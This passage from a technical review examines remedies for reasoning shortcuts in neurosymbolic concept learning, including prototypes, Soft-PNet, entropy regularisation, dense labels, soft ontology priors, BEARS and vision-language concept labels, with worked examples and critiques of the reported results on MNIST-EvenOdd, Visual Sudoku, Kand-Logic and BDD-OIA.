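In *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations. This left 7,946 training images, about half of the original number.

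Some concepts also seem to have the wrong names. After this cleaning, Andolfi and Giunchiglia list 2,397 images with obstacles on the left, but the original table by Xu, Yang and colleagues lists only 666 in the whole collection. Removing images can't increase a count, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. They also list the counts for the left-turn and right-turn lanes the other way round from the original table. The mistakes may be only in the tables, but if the names in the data are wrong too, some rules connect the wrong concepts to the actions, and a network that recognised the scene correctly would seem to break them.

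The driving experiment therefore gives no good evidence that prototypes help a network learn the right concepts from real scenes. It is also only weak evidence against them, because even a network that identified every concept correctly would not match many of the annotations.

Bortolotti and colleagues offer an alternative, SDD-OIA, made up of computer-generated street scenes with the same concepts and actions. Every concept is visible in the image, and researchers can choose which combinations appear in training. Without prototypes, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 0.80 for actions and 0.49 for concepts. Its action score fell to 0.62 under rules that let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. Andolfi and Giunchiglia did not test prototypes on these scenes.

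## Using prototypes to choose among assignments the rules allow

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method still needs a rule loss, such as semantic loss, which someone has to write for each task. In September 2026, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* introduced Soft-PNet, a system that aims to work without a rule loss. It stores concept assignments that satisfy the rules, uses prototypes to find those that best match the images, and trains the network to predict them.

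Soft-PNet builds on an older method, softened symbol grounding, which also searches the permitted assignments but uses only the network's predictions to guide the search.

### Searching without labelled concepts

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems*, wanted to fix a weakness of methods like abductive learning, in which the network trains on a single permitted assignment and becomes more likely to repeat it, even if it is wrong. Softened symbol grounding spreads the choice over several assignments. If p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to assignment c, the weight of c is

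w(c) = p(c | x)^(1/γ) / Σ_{c′} p(c′ | x)^(1/γ)

where the sum runs over all permitted assignments and γ is called the temperature. At a very high temperature, all permitted assignments have nearly the same weight. Near zero, the most probable one has almost all of it. Training starts with γ at 1 and gradually lowers it.

There are often too many assignments to sum over, so Li and colleagues sample them with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk from one permitted assignment to another. The algorithm always accepts a move to a more probable assignment, and accepts a move from c to a less probable c′ with probability (p(c′ | x) / p(c | x))^(1/γ).

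Sometimes no small change leads to another permitted assignment. Suppose a handwritten formula is labelled 42 and currently read as 4 × 9 + 3 + 3. Changing any single symbol gives a different result. Li and colleagues therefore remove some symbols, here the first and last digits, and change another, such as the 9 to an 8. A constraint solver then fills the gaps, giving 4 × 8 + 3 + 7.

On formulas with seven symbols, gradually lowering the temperature brought symbol accuracy to 80–83%, compared with 55% when γ was 0.001 throughout. A second stage trained only on formulas whose predicted symbols gave the right result, and raised the best score to 98.6%, still without any symbol labels.

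This works only if the training data favour the correct reading. An untrained network's preferences among the pairs that sum to 10 are unrelated to what the images show. If its early guesses lead to a shortcut, searching longer does not help, because in MNIST-EvenOdd all 36 relabellings fit the training sums equally well. The 6,000 training formulas, which mix nine digits and four operators, presumably leave far fewer alternatives.

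### One training step by hand

Soft-PNet starts with one labelled image of each concept. It makes a few altered copies of each image and averages their embeddings into a prototype. Training then goes as follows:

1. Before training, a program fills the store with assignments. For two digits, it can store all 100 ordered pairs.
2. When a training example first comes up, the system looks up stored assignments that give its label. It scores each one by multiplying the prototype probabilities of its concepts and keeps the K best as candidates.
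3. Whenever the example comes up again, the system proposes a change to each candidate and uses the Metropolis rule to accept or reject it.
4. The system turns the scores into weights with the formula above, using only the K candidates. For each image, it adds up the weights of the candidates that contain each concept. The totals are the target probabilities.
5. A gradient step moves the network's predictions towards the targets. It also reduces the episodic loss on the labelled images.

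Suppose two images show a 3 and a 7, and their label is 10. Nine ordered pairs fit this label, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The distances to the prototypes give the first image a probability of 0.50 of being a 3, 0.30 of being an 8, 0.13 of being a 2 and 0.01 for every other digit. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.40 for a 7, 0.33 for a 1, 0.20 for a 2 and 0.01 for every other digit. With K = 3, the system keeps these pairs:

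| Pair | Score | Weight if γ = 1 | Weight if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.2000 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0600 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.01 × 0.33 = 0.0033 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If γ is 1, the target for the first image is 0.76 for a 3, 0.23 for an 8 and 0.01 for a 9. The target for the second image is 0.76 for a 7, 0.23 for a 2 and 0.01 for a 1. The target for a 1 is low, even though the network had given it quite a high probability, because the first image would then have to be a 9, which it does not resemble.

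The loss for each image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ t log(t / p), where t is the target and p the prediction for each digit. It is zero when the target and prediction agree for every digit. Here it is about 0.26 for the first image and 0.48 for the second.

When the example comes up again, the system might propose replacing the candidate (3, 7) with (8, 2). If the probabilities had not changed, it would accept the replacement with probability 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 at a temperature of 1, and 0.09 at a temperature of 0.5. It would always accept a proposal to replace (8, 2) with (3, 7).

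For MNIST-EvenOdd, the researchers used only the highest-scoring pair as the target, so in this example the network would train on 3 and 7 as if those labels were certain. This is very close to abductive learning with prototypes. The random walk matters little here, because the training sums allow at most nine pairs and a program can score them all.

### How much of the rule loss is gone

Soft-PNet uses the same loss formula for every task, but the formula is similar to a rule loss. Li and colleagues proved that their method has the same gradient as DeepProbLog and semantic loss if γ stays at 1. This also applies to Soft-PNet if the candidates include every permitted assignment. In the example, the probability of a 3 given the label is 0.75 when calculated from all nine pairs and 0.76 when calculated from the three candidates. Soft-PNet therefore approximates the usual loss with a list of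 assignments, and lowering the temperature makes the targets sharper.

For each task, programmers have to write a program that generates the store and a procedure for proposing changes, but they no longer have to turn the rules into a differentiable formula. The researchers also adjusted the temperature and the weight of the loss for each task.

### Results on three tasks

The researchers tested Soft-PNet on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and Visual Sudoku. In Visual Sudoku, each input is a 4 × 4 board filled with MNIST images of the digits 1 to 4. A board is labelled valid if every row, column and 2 × 2 block contains each digit once, and invalid otherwise. The researchers used 300 training boards, half of them valid, and one labelled image of each digit.

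The table shows average accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations. "Prototypes and semantic loss" is a rerun of the 2025 method.

| Task | Method | Concepts | Labels | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Softened grounding | 27.3% ± 11.5 | 5.1% ± 4.7 | – |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Prototypes and semantic loss | 85.4% ± 17.2 | 73.8% ± 29.8 | 70.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Soft-PNet | 96.4% ± 6.3 | 93.0% ± 12.2 | 60.2 |
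| Visual Sudoku | Softened grounding | 31.8% ± 16.0 | 75.8% ± 9.7 | – |
| Visual Sudoku | Prototypes and semantic loss | 98.8% ± 0.3 | 91.2% ± 2.3 | 43.4 |
| Visual Sudoku | Soft-PNet | 98.6% ± 0.6 | 89.8% ± 4.0 | 21.5 |
| Kand-Logic | Prototypes and semantic loss | 91.5% ± 2.3 | 83.8% ± 3.7 | 89.8 |
| Kand-Logic | Soft-PNet | 90.3% ± 2.2 | 81.6% ± 7.4 | 76.5 |

Soft-PNet got 93% of the sums right on the mixed pairs missing from MNIST-EvenOdd's training set, as expected from a network that classifies 96.4% of single digits correctly. This is good evidence that it learned the digits themselves.

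The large gap between Soft-PNet and softened grounding is harder to interpret. Softened grounding received no labelled images and used a different network, LeNet. It also trained for 10 passes through the digit pairs and 20 through the boards, whereas Li and colleagues had used 1,000 passes, with ten steps of the random walk before each gradient step. With 300 boards, their original version got 91% to 94% of the boards right, compared with 76% in the new test.

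More training would not have solved the problem with the digits, though. Sudoku's rules hold under all 24 ways of naming the four digits. A network that distinguished the digits with 96% accuracy but named them at random would get 25% of the digits and about 76% of the boards right on average. Softened grounding's scores were close to these. The increase from 31.8% to 98.6% therefore probably comes mostly from the four labelled images. The comparison would have been fairer if softened grounding had used the same images.

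Soft-PNet and the 2025 method were about equally accurate on Visual Sudoku and Kand-Logic. Soft-PNet took half as long per pass on Sudoku and about 15% less time on the other two tasks.

### A second test of the 2025 method

In the rerun, the 2025 prototype method with semantic loss averaged 85.4% digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd, with a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 98% and 1 point in the original experiments. Eight runs near 94% and two near 50% would produce the new average and spread. A network would score about 50% if it recognised the even digits but took a shortcut for the odd ones.

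Both experiments used the same type of network, the same number of training pairs, 10 passes through the data and ten random seeds. They differed in other ways:

| | Original experiment | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled image of each digit | Chosen at random | The first one in the training data |
| Altered copies of each labelled image | None, or 223 in a variant | 3 |
| Pairs per gradient step | 32 | 64 |
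| Test pairs | Apparently the training combinations | One even and one odd digit |

The new test pairs can't explain the lower digit score, because the network processes each image separately. The larger batches might, since they halve the number of gradient steps from 2,100 to 1,050. The choice of labelled images could also matter, because if the first image of a 4 in the training data is unusual, it would make every run harder. But the labelled images were presumably the same in all ten runs, so they can't explain why some runs did so much worse than others.

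The number of practice episodes may have differed too. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 100 per pass through the data, while Soft-PNet used 50 per batch, or about 5,250 per pass. With so few labelled images, that many episodes could make a network fit them too closely. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

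The rerun does not seem to have been faulty in general. On Kand-Logic, it recognised 91.5% of the concepts, close to the original 92%, despite using 3,000 training scenes instead of 4,000 and one extractor instead of two. Label accuracy was 84%, compared with 88% originally, but the concept F1 score was 82%, ten points lower than originally.

Most likely, one labelled image per digit is often enough for the 2025 method, but its success depends on details of training. The original standard deviation of 1 point made the method look more dependable than it is.

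Soft-PNet may have a milder form of the same problem, since its digit scores are consistent with nine runs near 98.5% and one near 78%. Its 11-point lead over the rerun is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Its average is slightly below the 98% from the original experiments.

### What removing each part did

The researchers also removed parts of Soft-PNet one at a time and trained it again on Visual Sudoku:

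| Version | Digits right | Boards right | Board F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| No prototypes when scoring candidates | 90.0% | 59.9% | 32.0% |
| One candidate instead of 100 | 73.0% | 50.6% | 2.7% |
| No projection in the random walk | 98.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% |

Without the prototypes, the system still recognised 90% of the digits. Board labels alone don't determine which of the 24 namings is correct, so the labelled images must still have trained the network, presumably through the episodic loss. The result therefore shows how much prototypes help in choosing candidates, but not how the system would perform without any labelled concepts.

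The fall in board F1 from 88.5% to 32.0% follows from the digit errors. The system has to read all 16 digits correctly to recognise a valid board, apart from rare cases in which errors cancel out. With 90% accuracy per digit, this happens about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). If the system recognises nearly all invalid boards, its board accuracy is about 59% and its F1 score for valid boards is about 31%. These figures are very close to the reported results, so the fall does not suggest a reasoning shortcut.

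According to the paper, removing the prototypes hurt performance most, but the version with one candidate did worse than the version without prototypes on every measure, probably because it rarely trained on the correct board. The store contained all 288 valid boards, and the system drew ten times as many boards as it kept. With 100 candidates, it drew 1,000 times and almost certainly found the correct board. If the version with one candidate drew only ten boards, the correct one was among them about 3% of the time.

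The last version proposed changes to single digits and rejected any that broke the rules. Changing one digit of a valid board always breaks the rules, so every change was rejected and the candidates stayed the same. The system still did almost as well as before, which suggests that the random walk contributed very little on this task.

### When the store is incomplete

The store contained every digit pair for MNIST-EvenOdd and every valid board for Visual Sudoku. Soft-PNet made candidates for invalid boards by taking valid ones and repeating a digit in a row, column or block. The researchers had created the dataset's invalid boards the same way, so Soft-PNet had a hint about what they looked like.

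Of the three tasks, only Kand-Logic has an incomplete store. Its nine objects can form 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) different scenes, about 200 million of which have the label 1. For each training scene, the system drew 20,000 stored scenes and kept the best 20 that fitted the label.

If the store is a random sample, even the best of 20,000 scenes will typically match only about 14 of the 18 shapes and colours in the training scene. The random walk proposed only 20 changes to each candidate, one per pass, so many candidates probably still contained mistakes at the end. Training can tolerate some mistakes, because each correct shape or colour should appear in more candidates than either wrong one.

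Kand-Logic doesn't require an incomplete list. A program can calculate the probability of each pattern for each of the three images and combine the results, without going through millions of scenes. The 2025 method used a rule loss on the same task and was slightly more accurate. The experiments therefore don't show that Soft-PNet can solve problems too large for an exact rule loss.

The researchers expect Soft-PNet's speed advantage to grow in tasks such as adding numbers with many digits, but they haven't tested this. Such addition could be difficult for the method because a store would have to represent the possible combinations of digits, whereas an exact program only needs to track running totals. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the store limits how well the system can learn concepts, and they list multi-digit addition and BDD-OIA as future tests.

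## Other remedies for reasoning shortcuts, compared with prototypes

Prototypes add a few concept labels to the training signal, whether they are used with a rule loss or inside Soft-PNet. Other remedies add a different kind of information, and several need no concept labels. If one of them worked as well, there would be little reason to build prototypes.

### What each remedy adds

Marconato and colleagues analysed several remedies in 2023. MNIST-EvenOdd is a convenient test case because we can work out which of its 35 shortcuts each remedy should eliminate. Each shortcut shifts the even digits by a and the odd digits by b, where a and b lie between 0 and 5.

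**Reconstruction** adds a decoder, a second network that redraws the input from the predicted concepts and some extra numbers describing the handwriting style, and the loss rises when the copy is poor. If a network classifies both 2 and 8 as 5, the predicted concept doesn't determine which one to draw. When the decoder redraws each image from its own concept, only the one-to-one shortcut, with a = b = 5, remains. The published formula redraws the whole pair at once, which is less strict and leaves three shortcuts. For example, 0 and 8 both become 4 when a = 4 and b = 0, but the decoder can still draw the right one by using the other digit in the pair. The analysis also assumes that the style numbers don't reveal the digit. If they do, the decoder can draw a perfect copy from wrong concepts.

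**Entropy** regularisation discourages the network from using only a few concepts. It averages the predictions over many inputs and adds the penalty

1 − (1/k) Σᵢ H(p̄ᵢ)

where k is the number of concepts to predict for each input, p̄ᵢ is the average prediction for concept i, and H is the entropy, scaled so that a perfectly even distribution has the value 1. If all training pairs are equally common, the correct digits have a penalty of 0.02, since some digits occur twice as often as others. The three-digit shortcut with a = 3 and b = 2 has a penalty of 0.53. The shortcut with a = b = 5 only exchanges names, so it has the same penalty as the correct solution. The term can also be misleading when a concept is rare. In BDD-OIA, "no lane on the left" is true in 0.6% of frames, but the penalty is lowest when the network predicts it half the time.

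**Dense labels** mark every occurrence of some concepts. Marconato and colleagues labelled all the 4s and 9s, or about 3,360 images if the pairs are equally common. No shortcut remains, because these labels cover one even and one odd digit.

**More rules** can come from a second task on the same images, such as predicting the product as well as the sum. The products 24 and 32 rule out every value of a except 0, and the odd pairs do the same for b. Marconato and colleagues tested three methods this way on a smaller task that used three pairs of digits. Training on sums alone gave a concept F1 score of about 0% with every method. Training on products alone gave 38% with DeepProbLog, 76% with semantic loss and 78% with Logic Tensor Networks. Training on both gave at least 98% with every method. However, somebody has to find a second task that depends on the same concepts and collect labels for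 it.

### The comparison on MNIST-EvenOdd

Andolfi and Giunchiglia reran the 2023 code for the first three remedies and compared the results with their prototypes. These are the F1 scores for digits:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dense labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
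| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Reconstruction and dense labels | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Entropy and dense labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that the older remedies (entropy, dense labels and reconstruction) match prototypes only when all three are combined. In their own figures, however, entropy and dense labels are enough for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. In the original 2023 experiments, those two remedies together scored 0.88 with DeepProbLog and 0.99 with Logic Tensor Networks, and adding reconstruction raised DeepProbLog's score to 0.96.

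No combination worked well with semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues suspect this is because their version of semantic loss has an extra layer, which learns to predict the sum from the concept scores. This layer can predict 99% of the sums correctly from digits that don't add up to them.

Prototypes did well with all three methods and used ten labelled images instead of thousands. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prototypical networks had a different image network. In a later rerun, prototypes with semantic loss recognised only 85% of the digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also didn't try the entropy term on an ordinary network with the same ten labelled images, which would show whether the prototypes themselves are necessary.

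### Why labelling 4 and 9 was not enough

Dense labels should have eliminated every shortcut, yet on their own they gave scores between 0.01 and 0.22.

Processing both images together allows far more relabellings, but it doesn't explain the low scores in either set of experiments. In Marconato and colleagues' experiments, every network processed the digits separately, and scores with dense labels still ranged from 0.1% to 21.5%. In the 2025 experiments, half the training pairs contain a 4 or a 9. If the network recognises that digit and predicts the right sum, it must have the other digit right too. Even a joint network that fitted all the labels would therefore recognise at least half the digits in pairs of this kind. Accuracy was only 1% with DeepProbLog, 26% with Logic Tensor Networks and 30% with semantic loss.

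The networks therefore didn't fit their training signal. DeepProbLog would have reached 25% accuracy by recognising only the 4s and 9s, so it failed even on the digits with labels. In the 2023 experiments, Logic Tensor Networks scored 98% on sums and 0.2% on digits. Since they derive the sum from the predicted digits, they must have learned a shortcut that contradicted the concept labels.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network has already settled in the shortcut with a = 3, where it classifies 4 as 7 and 8 as 5. The concept labels pull the 4 towards its correct name. But 4 + 5 is 9 instead of 12, so the rule pulls it back. Let q be the probability of the correct name for a 4, and w the weight of the concept labels relative to the rule. As long as the other digits keep their wrong names, the loss for each 4 is

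−w log q − log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = w/(1 + w), or 0.5 if the weights are equal. At that point, pairs of a 4 and an 8 don't push the network to relabel the 8, while pairs of a 2 and an 8 keep its label at 5. With DeepProbLog's loss and equally common pairs, the network can escape only if w is greater than 2. The correct solution has a lower loss, but training can't reach it in small steps because the labels of all five even digits have to change together.

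This would also explain why entropy and dense labels work much better together. The entropy term may stop the network from settling on a few digits before the concept labels take effect. Training with several different weights would test this. A prototypical network has some protection from the same problem, since its labelled images tie each prototype to a digit from the start.

The older remedies had some effect on BDD-OIA even when used alone. Marconato and colleagues found that entropy raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39% to 48% and slightly raised its action score. Concept labels raised the concept score to about 60%, but the action score fell from 71% to 68%.

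### Adding rules step by step

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tested how much extra rules help. Its method, MatLP, stores the rules in a matrix. One row might encode the rule that z, a statement that must stay false, is true if the sum is 5 and the images are not a 2 and a 3. If the network gives "a 2 and a 3" a truth value of 0.7, z gets a value of 0.3, and the loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36.

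Takemura and Inoue used MNIST-Half, which contains only the digits 0 to 4. It starts with four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These determine 0 and 1 but leave three ways to assign values to the other digits. They then added more sums and training pairs that show them. The table gives average digit accuracy over ten runs. NeurASP is an older system that uses a logic solver during training.

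| Sums added | MatLP | NeurASP, pairs listed | NeurASP, plain arithmetic | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 91.5% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| All three | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 19.1% | 0.2% |

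Zeros and ones make up 41% of the test digits, so the scores near 41% are what a shortcut would produce. Including 0 + 2 leaves only the correct names, because it determines the 2, which determines the 3 and the 4. MatLP still reached only 68%, and NeurASP with plain arithmetic didn't improve. As with the dense labels, removing the logical ambiguity didn't ensure that training found the right answer.

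Takemura and Inoue conclude that systems do better when each network output corresponds to exactly one logical statement. The evidence for this is weak, because neither Logic Tensor Networks nor DeepProbLog seems to have learned the task. Logic Tensor Networks' score of 19.1% equals the share of zeros, so it probably classified every digit as 0. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, far below what guessing would achieve.

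The form of the rules also matters. In the published example, a sum of 5 requires a 2 followed by a 3, although arithmetic would also allow a 1 and a 4, so the rule comes close to labelling the concepts directly.

A second experiment tested a rule that a network can satisfy by never meeting its condition. The training data had no labels for 6, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can obey this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The network trained with semantic loss did this and recognised none of the sixes. DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised none, while MatLP recognised 92%. DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog based on grammar rules, recognised 98% without MatLP's one-to-one design. When 9 was the missing digit, MatLP's recognition rate fell to 66%, while DeepStochLog's was 96%.

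### A prior over concepts

Rules can also describe which concepts tend to occur together, even when the label doesn't depend on it. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, multiply the probability of each concept assignment c by

exp(−β Σⱼ λⱼvⱼ(c))

where vⱼ measures how badly c violates rule j, λⱼ is the weight of that rule and β is the strength of the whole prior. Suppose a network gives a red light a probability of 0.8 and a green light 0.6, and the label is "stop", which requires a red light. The label alone leaves the green light at 0.6. A rule against having both lights, with βλ = 1, lowers it to 0.36. A hard rule would lower it to 0.

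Mistakes in a soft rule can do less damage than mistakes in a hard one. If a hard rule wrongly excludes a real situation, the correct concepts get a probability of zero and training can't recover them, whereas a soft rule only makes them less likely.

Song and Hoehndorf tested the prior on a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a single stop-or-forward label. They also used MNIST-Half and a form of MNIST-Addition in which the order of the two digits followed a rule that the sum doesn't reveal. These are concept F1 scores, averaged over ten runs:

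| Method | BDD-OIA, six concepts | MNIST-Addition | MNIST-Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Same rules, made hard | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Soft prior | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Trained on all concept labels | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

On the road scenes, the gain over the hard rules was small but statistically significant. Label accuracy was about 77% for every method, including the one trained on all the concept labels, so it could not be used to tell which method had learned better concepts.

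The gain on MNIST-Addition depended on the rule about order, without which the score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. With the rule, nearly all the digits were correct in nine of ten runs when the system also used the prior and its predicted sum to choose them. But Marconato and colleagues had shown that this task has no shortcuts for a network that treats both images in the same way, so a different network design would have avoided the problem that the prior solved.

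The prior can also only influence training before the network becomes completely certain of one assignment. Training maximises the weighted probability of the correct label divided by the weighted probability of all labels. Once the network is completely certain, the prior affects both quantities equally and cancels out, so a confident shortcut still gets the best possible score.

Wrong rules remain a risk. Deleting rules at random reduced concept quality gradually, but when Song and Hoehndorf added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the predicted concepts moved towards that shortcut as the rule's weight increased.

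### Reporting uncertainty instead of removing it

BEARS, a method from 2024, assumes that the data may not determine the concepts and tries to make the network's predictions uncertain when that is the case. It trains several concept networks and adds a loss term that encourages their predictions to differ. If three networks fit all the sums but classify the same image of a 4 as a 4, a 7 and a 9 respectively, their average gives each digit a probability of one third. A user can then see that the concept shouldn't be trusted and, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out, which examples are worth labelling.

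Song and Hoehndorf measured this with *calibration error*, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A network that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. They compared one network with an ensemble of three:

| Task | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, three networks | Concept F1, one network | Concept F1, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
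| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MNIST-Addition | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| MNIST-Half | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Three-bit logic task | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Calibration improved on three of the four tasks, but the concepts themselves did not improve consistently. On the road scenes, the soft prior gave better concepts but poor calibration, with an error of 0.35. The version of BEARS tested takes its final concepts from only one of the three networks, so the results may not show the method at its best.

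### Concept labels from vision-language models

All these remedies matter less if concept labels are easy to obtain. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can label every photograph in a collection by answering questions such as "does this bird have a black wing?"

In April 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared such labels with expert ones and concluded that the models were "not yet an accurate substitute". Concept bottleneck models trained on the automatic labels predicted concepts less accurately, and on some datasets their concepts were also more entangled. The paper suggested that better models might narrow the gap, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so the paper's conclusion may no longer hold for everyday concepts.

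*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic labels with a small number of expert labels. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values at new points from nearby known ones, to spread the expert labels through the vision-language model's embedding space. Concepts were more accurate than with automatic labels alone, even when experts labelled only 1% of the data. The method resembles the idea behind prototypes, but its embedding space comes from a model already trained on a vast number of images, and it needs no logical rules.

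Labelling one per cent of a dataset can still be a lot of work. In the bird collection, it would mean making about 13,000 judgements across about 118 photographs. In BDD-OIA, it would mean labelling about 160 frames, slightly more than the 126 that Andolfi and Giunchiglia used.

Neither study compared automatic labels with prototypes on a task that has reasoning shortcuts. For digits, coloured shapes or visible pedestrians, a current model could probably supply enough labels to make a method designed for ten labelled images unnecessary. Labels are more likely to be scarce for medical findings that require a specialist, or for concepts that a single image doesn't show, such as which pedestrian made the driver stop.

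### Costs and ways of failing

The remedies differ most in what someone has to supply and in what goes wrong when they don't work:

| Remedy | Information required | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples, ideally of every concept | Choosing and labelling typical examples | Some runs still settle in a shortcut |
| Reconstruction | None beyond the inputs | Training a decoder, which is hard for complex scenes | Style numbers can carry the information that the concepts lack |
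| Entropy | Concepts that are about equally common | Very little | Exchanged names have the same penalty, and rare concepts get too many predictions |
| Dense labels | Every occurrence of certain concepts | Often thousands of labels | Training can settle in a shortcut that contradicts the labels |
| More rules or tasks | Extra labels or new combinations of concepts | Finding tasks that share the same concepts | Training can stay in a shortcut that the new rules exclude |
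| Soft prior | Reliable rules about which concepts occur together | Expert time and compiling the rules | Wrong rules favour wrong concepts |
| BEARS | None beyond the usual training data | Training several networks | The concepts can stay wrong, even if the uncertainty is visible |
| Vision-language models | A model that can recognise the concepts | Running the model and checking its labels | The same mistake can affect every image of a concept |

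## Spurious image features that prototypes and rules can miss

If every 3 in the training set is on red paper, the network can't learn from the labelled threes whether to recognise the digit or the colour. Rules can help, depending on which images have the colour.

### A red corner on every 3

Suppose the threes in MNIST-EvenOdd came from an office whose paper has a red corner. All the labelled threes have the corner, and so do 99% of the other threes. No other digit has it.

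The network turns each image into two numbers. The first describes the shape, with 0 for a 3 and 1 for an 8. The second is 3 if the image has a red corner and 0 if it doesn't. The prototype for 3 is then (0, 3) and the prototype for 8 is (1, 0):

| Image | Embedding | Squared distance to 3 | Squared distance to 8 | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with a corner | (0, 3) | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 8 without a corner | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
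| 3 without a corner | (0, 0) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 with a corner | (1, 3) | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Nearly all the training threes and eights belong to the first two rows, where the losses on the labelled images and on the sums are both close to zero. If all training pairs are equally common, there are about 1,680 threes, of which 17 have no corner. A network that misread all 17 would still get 99.7% of the sums right. These 17 pairs raise the rule loss, but the network could reduce it again by memorising them. If every 3 had a corner, no part of the training loss would penalise the network for using the corner.

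Checks based on the theory of reasoning shortcuts miss this problem. Apart from the 17 exceptions, all threes lie closest to the same prototype, as separability requires, and that prototype has the right name. The predicted digits also match the true ones on any test set that has the same red corners. The failure appears only in tests on threes without red corners or on other digits with them.

Ordinary networks fail in this way on ColorMNIST, an older dataset in which each digit has its own colour during training but not in the test. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network that classified 100% of the training digits correctly but only 23% of the test digits.

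### When the rules do help

The outcome is different if only the labelled threes have red corners. Suppose the second number in the embedding is s for an image with a corner. A plain 3 at (0, 0) has a squared distance of s² to the prototype for 3 and 1 to the prototype for 8, so the network classifies it correctly only if s is less than 1. While s is greater than 1, every plain 3 produces a wrong sum. As long as the network recognises the other digit in each pair, the rule loss pushes s down. Training on the labelled images alone would have left the network dependent on the corner.

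Rules can also help when the feature indicates the label but not the concept. Suppose that in ordinary MNIST-Addition, with all 100 pairs of digits, the left image has a red corner whenever the sum is 10. A network that maps pairs directly to sums could answer 10 whenever it detects red. A neurosymbolic predictor that processes the images separately can't do this. The network can learn from other pairs to recognise the right digit, whose image has no red corner, and the sum then determines the left digit. If the right digit is 7, for example, the left must be 3. The red corner appears with nine different left digits, so the network has to use their shapes to tell them apart. Koh and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why backgrounds misled their concept bottleneck models less than an ordinary network.

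This protection disappears if both images have the corner. The network could then classify every digit with a red corner as a 5, and the sum would always be 10. This reasoning shortcut relies on a spurious feature, and labelled digits contradict it only if they include a digit other than 5 with a red corner, such as a 2.

A rule can even help without any labels if the spurious feature leads to impossible predictions. For example, a driving network that detects green lights partly from sunshine might see a red light on a sunny day and give "red light" a probability of 0.8 and "green light" 0.6. Under the rule that a light can't be both, semantic loss lowers the smaller probability faster, which here is the one for the wrong prediction. If the probabilities were swapped, it would lower the correct prediction's probability faster.

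### Removing bad prototypes by hand

If the training data can't separate a spurious feature from a concept, a person may be able to. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, tried this with ProtoPNet, the bird classifier whose prototypes stand for patches of training photographs. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, show a person the training images that match it best.
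2. If the person says that it shows something irrelevant, cut out that patch and add it to a list of forbidden patches.
3. Train the network further with an extra penalty. For each class, the penalty is the highest similarity between any of its prototypes and any forbidden patch.
4. Repeat until the person accepts all the prototypes.

A second penalty can keep the network from forgetting prototypes that the person marks as good.

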